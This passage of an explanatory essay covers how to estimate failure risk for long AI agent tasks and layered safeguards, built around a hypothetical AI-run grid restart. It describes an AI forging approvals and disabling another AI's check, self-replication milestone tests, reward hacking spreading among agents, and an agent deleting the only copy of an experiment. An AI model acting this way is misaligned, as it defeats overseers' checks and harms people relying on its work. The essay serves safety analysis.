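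Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, its error rate fell back to roughly the level of the short task. These were arithmetic exercises for two small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. But a planner who measures the restart AI's success rate on single orders and raises it to the 200th power relies on the assumption that failed here. The planner could instead test full-length restarts, or give the AI a fresh start at each stage with a verified description of the grid's state.

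### How long runs go wrong

Experiments with more realistic tasks also show that length alone does not determine the chance of failure. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports 23,392 runs, some with an added memory tool, of ten models with publicly downloadable weights on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Success generally fell as tasks got longer. With the standard set-up, it averaged 76.3% on tasks that take people up to five minutes and 52.1% on those that take two hours or more.

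DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 80% on the longest, which were at least 24 times as long. A constant hazard per human minute would have reduced it to 17% or less.

Khanal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that success falls faster than compounding would predict. They treated tasks in the third of their four length groups as about four times as long as those in the shortest group. For the model Qwen3 30B, that gave a predicted success rate of 33%, compared with 22% in the experiment. But tasks in the third group take people 30 minutes to two hours, at least six times as long as the shortest ones. Using these times lowers the prediction to 19% or less, slightly below the model's actual rate.

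Human minutes may be the wrong unit for measuring task length. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. As tasks got longer, the models' average scores, which give credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

GLM-4.5 Air also stopped before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues took this as a sign that one error leads to others, but it fits at least as well with Zhao's finding that a longer task can make the opening steps harder.

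#### One error leading to another

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that errors come in clusters. The paper analyses 2,518 records of agents working on software, computer-use and scientific tasks. In the software and computer-use records, each step was labelled correct or wrong.

| | Software | Computer use |
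|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Part of this difference probably arises because some tasks are harder than others, so wrong steps cluster in the same runs even if none causes another. But Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify the mistakes, and the models attributed many of them to earlier mistakes. Those not attributed to earlier mistakes fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

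Clustering concentrates errors in fewer runs, so more runs contain none. At the software rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, only 25% of 28-step runs would contain no error, but with clustering about 42% would. Applying the compounding formula to the average error rate therefore overstates the chance of failure for an operation that a single error would ruin. If the operation can succeed despite an isolated error, assuming independence can understate that chance, because a second error is likely to follow before anyone has corrected the first.

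Recovery depended heavily on feedback. After a first mistake, software agents solved the task 72% of the time, often because a failed test revealed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but solved only 19% of such tasks, because their surroundings gave them less help in finding and confirming a correction. In 84.1% of failed runs by these two kinds of agents, the last step looked correct. A planner should therefore not assume that a restart is going well because the AI's latest order makes sense. Meters that show whether each district has power would give the AI and the operators feedback closer to what a software test provides.

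Another AI may not find the mistake either. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to pick out the first wrong step in a failed run. The highest accuracy was 32.3% on computer-use runs and 26.8% on software runs. These results suggest that a planner should measure the miss rate before relying on the 1-in-10 figure in the grid example. They do not contradict that figure, because finding one step in a long record is harder than judging a single order.

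A successful run can still cause harm. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. One agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space. An estimate of how often an agent completes its task would count that run as a success.

### Splitting a task and voting on each step

A very long chain can succeed if its steps are simple enough to check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move, a single run would almost certainly include a mistake.

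The researchers gave each move to a separate agent and asked for the same move several times. In the main version, an answer won once it led by three votes. If each vote is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes agree, the chance that the wrong answer wins by k votes is:

e^k / (e^k + (1 − e)^k)

If 1 vote in 100 is wrong and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, which would still give the whole puzzle a 66% chance of failure. If 1 vote in 500 is wrong, the chance of failure falls to 0.8%. Voting therefore works over a million steps only if the individual answers are already very reliable.

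The puzzle suited this approach unusually well because a known rule determines every move from the current position and the previous move, so no agent needs to understand the rest of the solution. Voting also requires errors to be largely independent from one vote to the next. A few moves needed far more votes than the others, which suggested that the model tended to repeat the same mistake on them. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding suspicious answers, a step they call red-flagging.

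In the grid example, if the first AI's errors were independent each time it was asked, voting with a three-vote lead could cut the chance of a failed restart to 0.02%, even without the second AI or the human approver. But if a tenth of its errors recurred at every vote, perhaps because the network map was wrong, the wrong answer would win in at least 1 of 1,000 actions, and the chance of a failed restart would be at least 18%.

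### Chains that lead to danger

Sometimes the danger is that an AI agent will complete a chain, such as the steps needed to copy itself to another computer. Testers can divide the chain into milestones, start the agent from a prepared position before each one, and count how often it reaches that milestone.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such tests can show when the agent fails every time. They used a 2024 record in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra had each failed ten trials at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts (single tries at one milestone) an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the chain might exceed 1%.

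The answer depends on what a failure erases:

| What happens after a failure | Attempts with a risk below 1% |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the start | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
| The agent keeps the milestones it has passed | 10 |

The calculation uses the same reasoning as the rule of three, but with 97.5% confidence. Forty failures in a row would occur less than 2.5% of the time if the agent's chance of passing each milestone were above 8.8%. At that rate, it would pass all four in succession about 6 times in 100,000. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Within B attempts, such a run can end at B − 3 different points, so the risk is at most:

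(B − 3) × 0.088⁴

This stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. Unequal chances at the four milestones would make the product smaller, so the limit would still hold. The limit is slightly too cautious because it ignores the attempts that partial runs use up. A computer check of all the combinations of milestone rates that the record allows raised it to 185.

An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, however many failures come between them. At 8.8% per milestone, its chance of completing the chain is 0.8% after 10 attempts, just over 1% after 11, and above 99.9% after 169. Checkpoints that help an AI finish useful work can therefore also make a dangerous chain far more likely to succeed.

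For the restart AI, such a chain might be obtaining an administrator's password, switching off the second AI's check, forging the human's approval and sending a forbidden order. If the AI kept the password after failing at the next step, it could try that step again. Operators could force it to start over by changing the password and restoring all permissions after each failed attempt, if they noticed it.

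The limits hold only under three conditions. The agent must pass the milestones in order, with no other route to the goal. Every try must count towards the total number of attempts. Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must not exceed its chance in the tests. This third condition rules out an agent that learns from its failures. It also includes the transport assumption, which the tests do not check.

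A shared cause can also violate the last condition. Suppose that in 1 campaign out of 10, a hidden weakness lets the agent pass every milestone, and in the other nine it passes none. Tests across separate campaigns would show a 10% chance of passing each milestone. Multiplying the chances for two milestones gives a 1% chance of passing both on consecutive attempts, but the true chance is 10%.

Starting from a prepared position may also lead testers to underestimate the agent's chances. As Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note, Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone-based estimates can be lower than an agent's actual success rate on the whole task. This may be because an agent that reaches a milestone by its own route has information or tools that the testers did not include in the prepared position. The limit of 169 attempts would then be too high, even if the testers had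 recorded every trial correctly.

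## Failures that defeat several safeguards at once

The 2.0% estimate for the grid example multiplies the miss rates of the two checks. This is correct only if the human approver still catches nine in ten of the errors that the second AI missed. But a wrong entry in the network map could mislead both about the same order. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several steps or safeguards fail.

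### Shared causes in equipment

For equipment, analysts often use the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for nuclear reactors. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backup. If two components each fail with probability Q, the chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

Suppose either of two controllers can close a breaker, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million demands. With a β of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each controller's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, nearly always from a shared cause. Making each controller ten times as reliable, with the same β, would then make joint failures only about ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if failures were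 independent.

Beta factors from reactor records mostly lie between about 1% and 10%, depending on the component. Analysts often start from 10% when they have no better data.

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every component, which can be too pessimistic for larger groups. If three valves each fail once in 1,000 demands and 10% of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), all three fail together once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in a billion if failures were independent. The multiple Greek letter model adds γ, the share of failures affecting at least two valves that also affect the third. If γ is 0.3, all three fail together 3 times in 100,000 demands. The alpha-factor model uses the shares of failure events that disable exactly one, two or three components. Analysts can count these events in maintenance records.

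Most of those records come from normal operation. Vaishanav warns in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that common-cause failures become more likely in conditions worse than those a plant was designed for. A grid restart may be such a case, because the batteries at every substation are running down at the same time. A beta factor estimated from routine switching could therefore be too low for a restart.

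### Dependence between one check and the next

THERP, the source of the human-error tables, also gives formulas for the chance that someone fails a task after an earlier task has failed. In the table, k is the chance of failure if the tasks are independent. The last two columns apply the formulas to the human approver, with k = 0.1.

| Dependence | Formula | Human misses an error that the second AI missed | Chance of a failed restart |
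|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 2.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 23% | 4.5% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 10% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 18% |

All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a) × k, where k is the second task's usual failure rate and a is the degree of dependence, which can be 0, 5%, 14%, 50% or 100%. The second task is certain to fail in a fraction a of cases and fails at its usual rate in the rest. Analysts choose a level by judging how close the tasks are in time, place and function. The human approver sees each order seconds after the second AI has passed it, probably on a screen that shows the same data, so high dependence (50%) is a reasonable assumption. It raises the human's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.55 and the chance of a failed restart from 2.0% to 10%.

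The two AIs may also share blind spots. Suppose the second AI cannot detect 30% of the first AI's errors, perhaps because both learned from the same faulty manual, and misses 1 in 10 of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. If we also assume high dependence for the human check, the chance that an action is wrong and gets past both checks is 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.55, or about 1 in 490. The chance of a failed restart rises to 33%.

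The THERP handbook gave no documented basis for the percentages in its formulas and recommended revising them as data came in, according to Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (2026). Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park made new estimates from the errors of students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated degree of dependence was between 20% and 100%.

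Those estimates are probably too high. Each pair had only 12 to 16 runs, and all eight pairs included at least one run in which both actions failed. The researchers also assumed that a student would normally fail 1 action in 1,000, although the students failed one of the steps in a third of their runs. Using the one-in-three rate would cut the estimate for one pair from 53% to about 30%, which is still well above THERP's level for moderate dependence.

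### When dependence helps and when it hurts

Dependence between the steps of a chain can make failure less likely. Suppose each of the 200 switching actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and one failure ruins the restart. If the actions always failed together, the chance of a failed restart would be 0.01%. If no two actions ever failed in the same restart, the chance would be 2%, the highest possible figure. If the actions failed independently, it would be 1.98%. An analyst who knows the failure rate of each step but not how the steps depend on one another can therefore treat them as independent with little risk of underestimating the chance of failure.

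Assuming independence is much riskier when an operation fails only if every safeguard fails. The chance that they all fail together can be as high as the chance that the most reliable one fails. In theory it could be zero, if the human caught every error that the second AI missed, but shared data and shared difficulties make that unlikely. The figure that assumes independence is therefore close to the best a planner can realistically hope for.

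The worst case depends on which errors were used to measure the miss rates. Suppose tests with planted errors show that each check would miss an error on 1 in 10 of all orders. If the first AI's errors all fall on orders where both checks would miss them, the chance of a failed restart is 87%. If the second AI's miss rate was instead measured on the first AI's own errors, the worst case is 18%, because the second AI stops nine in ten of them. Testing a checker on the kind of errors it will have to catch therefore removes much of the uncertainty.

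These limits, called Fréchet bounds, are reliable only if the individual step rates are correct. If an analyst discovers a shared cause of failure that those rates left out, such as a faulty software update, the estimated rates go up, and so does the estimated chance of failure in a long chain.

### Why separately built programs fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make safeguards independent by having separate teams write them. In N-version programming, each team writes its own program from the same specification, and the system follows the output that most of the programs produce.

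In 1986, Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight published an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat that an interceptor should destroy. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. The researchers checked the results against those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

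The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on some tests, as many as eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, eight would fail together less than once in a billion billion tests. Butler and Finelli report that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level and that other researchers later confirmed the result.

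Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students, that they had followed no prescribed development method, and that more testing would have removed many of the faults. Most of the students had worked in computing for only a few months. Given these objections, we can expect fewer shared faults from professionals, but we can't assume there would be none. Les Hatton later argued that several versions would still usually be more reliable than one, even if their failures overlapped. His argument is compatible with Knight and Leveson's result, which concerned how much reliability an analyst could claim.

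Assuming that safeguards fail independently can greatly understate the chance that they fail together. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Experiments cannot show whether such reliable programs fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

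Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so teams that never communicate still tend to fail on the same ones. Let θ be the chance that a separately written program fails on a particular input. Two such programs both fail on it with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs and applying the definition of variance gives:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

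Multiplying the safeguards' average failure rates understates the chance that they fail together, unless every input is equally hard. The product leaves out the variance in failure rate across inputs, which is never negative.

Suppose two checkers of switching orders each miss 1% of errors in 90% of situations but 20% in the other 10%, such as when sensor readings are missing. Each checker misses 2.9% of errors on average, so if their misses were independent overall, both would miss 0.084% of errors. If their misses are independent only within each type of situation, both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.41%, about five times as many.

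Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result in 1989 to programs written by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is negative if one method does well where the other does badly. Suppose the planner replaces one of the two checkers with a cruder one that misses 20% of errors in ordinary situations but 1% in the difficult ones. The crude checker misses 18% of errors on average, six times as many as the one it replaced, but the new pair lets through 0.2%, about half as many as the old pair.

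### Shared errors among language models

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the approach again. But models from different companies learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so they may make more of the same mistakes than Knight and Leveson's students did.

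*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A more capable second AI checking the first one's work might therefore miss fewer errors overall, but share more of its remaining blind spots with the first.

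For a planner, the important figure is how often two checkers accept the same wrong order. If they miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study pairs drawn from 15 models. In one comparison, both models accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation was 0.25.

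That gap looks modest only because the models made so many errors. At the same correlation, two checkers that each miss 1 error in 10 would both miss the same error 3.3 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. If each missed 1 in 100, the factor would be 26. Correlation therefore matters most for reliable checkers, the ones a planner would want to depend on.

When the two miss rates are equal, ρ equals THERP's degree of dependence, so a ρ of 0.25 falls between THERP's moderate and high levels. If a third AI replaced the human approver in the grid example, with the same miss rate of 1 in 10 and a correlation of 0.25 with the second AI, the chance of a failed restart would be 6.3%.

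#### Larger panels

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Some of these items may have been ambiguous, since the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

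Researchers disagree about whether a panel is still worth having. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer. By contrast, *SynthAVE* (2026) found that a panel of 21 AI judges did better than any of its members, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. In the panels that did worse, weak models may have outvoted a strong one.

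Even an accurate figure for the correlation between pairs cannot show how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 open-ended maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Chen's explanation resembles the beta factor. On a share π of questions, every model fails, and on the others each fails independently with probability α. For m models:

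P(all fail) = π + (1 − π) × α^m

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves π unchanged. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. The question format also mattered. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model failed on 10 of them.

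Some pairs of models may make errors that are much closer to independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the error patterns of a Claude and a Gemini model over 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among other leading models. These figures compare the size of errors on each task, so they cannot be used directly in the formula for missed errors. None of these studies tested switching orders. A planner would have to measure the chosen pair of models on the job itself.

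### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work together can also lead one another into failure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid told the agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

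Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of that gap could be because some problems are easier to cheat on. But when Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

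This kind of dependence can make a joint failure far more likely. If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat in 0.5% of cases. But if the second agent saw that the first one's cheat had been accepted and then cheated too 94% of the time, both would cheat in 6.6% of cases.

Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After these early warnings, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after later ones. Vaid also planted single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

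The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The percentages therefore cannot be used as failure rates for a grid restart. But they show that testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem. If several AIs restarted different districts and shared a log, one AI could learn from the log that a false meter reading gets an order approved.

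Starting with a fresh agent may limit the spread of cheating. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record.

### Reducing shared failures

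A planner can try to keep the checks from all missing the same errors by using different models, giving the checkers different information, or adding physical interlocks that block dangerous actions. The table applies each remedy to the version of the grid example with a 33% chance of failure. The assumed effects are illustrative.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Chance of a failed restart |
|---|---|---|
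| None | – | 33% |
| A different model as the second AI | Shared blind spots fall from 30% to 22% of errors | 28% |
| Separate information for the human | Dependence on the second AI falls from high to low | 10% |
| Physical interlocks | They block 80% of wrong actions and fail once in 1,000 demands | 7.8% |
| All three | All of the above | 1.7% |

#### Different models

The first assumption follows Gorbett and colleagues, who found that choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. This did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal states and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

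In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found a larger benefit. The study used 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by one model, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. Song also could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews. Even the mixed pair missed 43.3% of the errors, far above the rate assumed for a single check in the grid example.

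#### Different information

The main argument for separate information comes from the fault tree. If a wrong entry in the network map makes 1 order in 1,000 wrong, and both checks rely on that map, these errors alone give an 18% chance of a failed restart, whichever models the planner uses. If the human instead compares each order with direct meter readings and misses 1 such error in 10, the chance falls to 2%.

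Direct evidence from AI reviewers is weak. Song hid the original requirements from some reviewers so they would judge the work on its own merits. The two weaker models improved by two or three percentage points on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms, and the strongest did not improve. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The study also took information away from reviewers, whereas the grid needs a second source of information. A planner could also hide the second AI's verdict until the human has decided, since the radiologists in the mammography study often followed wrong suggestions they had already seen.

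#### Physical interlocks

Interlocks have the strongest evidence, but only for the dangers they cover. A synchronism-check relay, for example, compares the voltages on the two sides of a breaker and blocks it from closing if they are out of step. It does not use the network map or depend on anyone's reading of the situation. Engineers can test a simple interlock far more thoroughly than an AI. Butler and Finelli accept that physical faults in two devices may be nearly independent if the devices are well shielded and have separate housings and power supplies.

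Separation does not protect against a shared design fault. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Interlocks also do not protect against dangers their designers did not consider. For example, the relay cannot detect whether a repair crew is working on the line. Before relying on the 80% in the table, a planner would have to list the wrong orders the AI might give and check which of them the interlocks would stop.

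#### Measuring the dependence that remains

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They asked two models about a statement and its opposite. If both models accepted both statements, they must have shared an error. On three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair accepted were false, and the check could prove at least 2% to 11% of the accepted claims false. It cannot detect a mistake that both models make consistently, such as relying on the same wrong map.

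When testers know the correct answers, the staged test with 100,000 practice orders measures the dependence directly, because the human sees only errors that the second AI missed. The planner then does not need THERP's formulas. If the human missed 55 of those 100 errors instead of 10, the chance of a failed restart would be roughly 9% to 12%, provided the test results carried over to a real blackout.

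## How past estimates compared with what happened

Even an estimate that allows for shared causes of failure can be badly wrong. The best way to find out how wrong is to compare old estimates with what happened. Crewed spaceflight and nuclear power have the longest records for this, because analysts in both fields have estimated the chance of disaster for about half a century.

### The Space Shuttle

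The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger and its crew on the 25th flight (1986) and Columbia and its crew on the 113th (2003). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects analysts' estimates over the years of the chance of losing a shuttle. The table adds the figure that NASA managers gave before Challenger. Its last column shows how likely two or more losses in 135 flights would be if each estimate were right.

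| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| J. H. Wiggins Company, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% to 0.009% |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 90% |
| First NASA PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 28% |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 11% |
| Full PRAs, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 65% to 44% |

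The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported the managers' figure. He found that working engineers put the risk near 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The two losses rule out the managers' figure and make the 1982 range, which came from engineering judgement, hard to believe. A year later, Weatherwax started from the same approach but made more use of failure data, and his estimate was far closer to the actual loss rate.

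The 1995 and 1998 estimates described the Shuttle after NASA had fixed the fault that destroyed Challenger, so they should be compared only with the 110 flights after that accident. NASA lost one crew in those flights. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is 57% under the 1995 estimate of 1 in 131 per flight and 38% under the 1998 estimate of 1 in 234, so the accident count does not show that either estimate was too low.

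The omissions in the two studies are a better reason to doubt them. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the 1995 study covered the propulsion elements but only three systems of the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The 1998 analysis did not integrate the Shuttle's elements. Yet in both accidents, a fault in one element destroyed another. Hot gas leaking past a seal in a booster ruptured Challenger's fuel tank, and foam from Columbia's fuel tank made a hole in the orbiter's wing.

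The later models agree well with the record. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) put the risk of loss per flight at 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, and compared this with two losses in the 129 flights up to then, or 1 in 65. But the team built the model knowing about both accidents, so the agreement is not a successful prediction. All 22 flights after Columbia returned safely, which would happen 77% of the time if the risk were 1 in 85 and 98% of the time if it were 1 in 1,000.

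The 2009 model also shows how much an estimate can change between versions, since an earlier version had given 1 in 67. Most of the drop in estimated risk came from changes NASA made after Columbia. For example, the estimated risk from debris during ascent fell from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840, partly because the tank shed less foam and partly because crews could now inspect and repair damage or wait for rescue. But a cracked turbine wheel in one of the orbiter's power units entered the list of the ten largest risks only because the analysts decided the old failure data for it were unsubstantiated.

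### Recalculating the risk of the first flights

As the Shuttle programme ended, NASA used its latest model to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) examined flights that followed important changes to the Shuttle or its operation. For each flight, NASA applied what it had learned in 30 years of flying to the design and procedures of the time.

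The result was a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight, rising to 1 in 10 by the fifth. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. It later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and far more debris began to hit the orbiter. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

For the first flight, 1 in 12 is a better figure than the 1 in 9 that some accounts give. The 1 in 9 comes from a February 2011 Florida Today article, quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011). The newspaper reported a risk of 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on the next 16. NASA had not yet released the study, so the newspaper probably saw an earlier version of the calculation. Both versions give about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger and differ only on the earliest ones. The published version also makes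 sense of a rise in risk after the first flights, because NASA disabled the ejection seats after the fourth.

The accident record is not enough to tell whether the published figures or the newspaper's were more accurate. The published figures imply about 2.4 crew losses in the first 25 flights, and the newspaper's imply about 2.6. NASA lost one crew in those flights. The chance of losing at most one was 29% under the published figures and 25% under the newspaper's.

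Both figures are also model outputs. Nobody can observe a flight's chance of failing, although *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding) plots the recalculated risk as the "actual" one. If the 2011 model overstated the danger from foam or booster seals, it also overstated the risk of the early flights.

Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to estimate the risk a thorough PRA would have found in 1981. They lowered the probabilities of debris damage and booster failure to present-day values, as if neither accident had happened. The estimated risk of the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. By this reckoning, a thorough PRA before the first flight would have left out most of the risk, and Weatherwax's 1 in 35 was about as good an estimate as anyone could have made at the time.

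Before the accidents, engineers knew that the booster seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but earlier successes had made them overconfident. Feynman described how reviewers accepted a risk because the Shuttle had flown with it before and survived. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes.

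### Counting reactor accidents

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt in an American power reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. How well this prediction has held up depends on which accidents and reactors an analyst counts. The last column of the table shows the chance of at least as many accidents as were counted, if the prediction were right.

| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 |
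|---|---|---|---|
| One: Three Mile Island, with American reactors only | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 17% |
| Three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Five: the same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Six: the three accidents in the second row and three smaller ones | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 | 1 in 7,000 |
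| Eight: the same six, with Fukushima's reactors counted separately | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 700,000 |

The last column assumes that the accidents were independent. The three Fukushima meltdowns were not, because one tsunami led to all of them, so the rows with five and eight accidents make the prediction look worse than it was.

The three smaller accidents happened at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. At Saint-Laurent, 50 kilograms of fuel melted in the first accident and a single channel of fuel in the second. Greifswald had a partial meltdown soon after the reactor entered service. Whether these accidents count depends on how a core-damage accident is defined. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) cites a common threshold of 1% of the core and counts only the five reactors at Three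 Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

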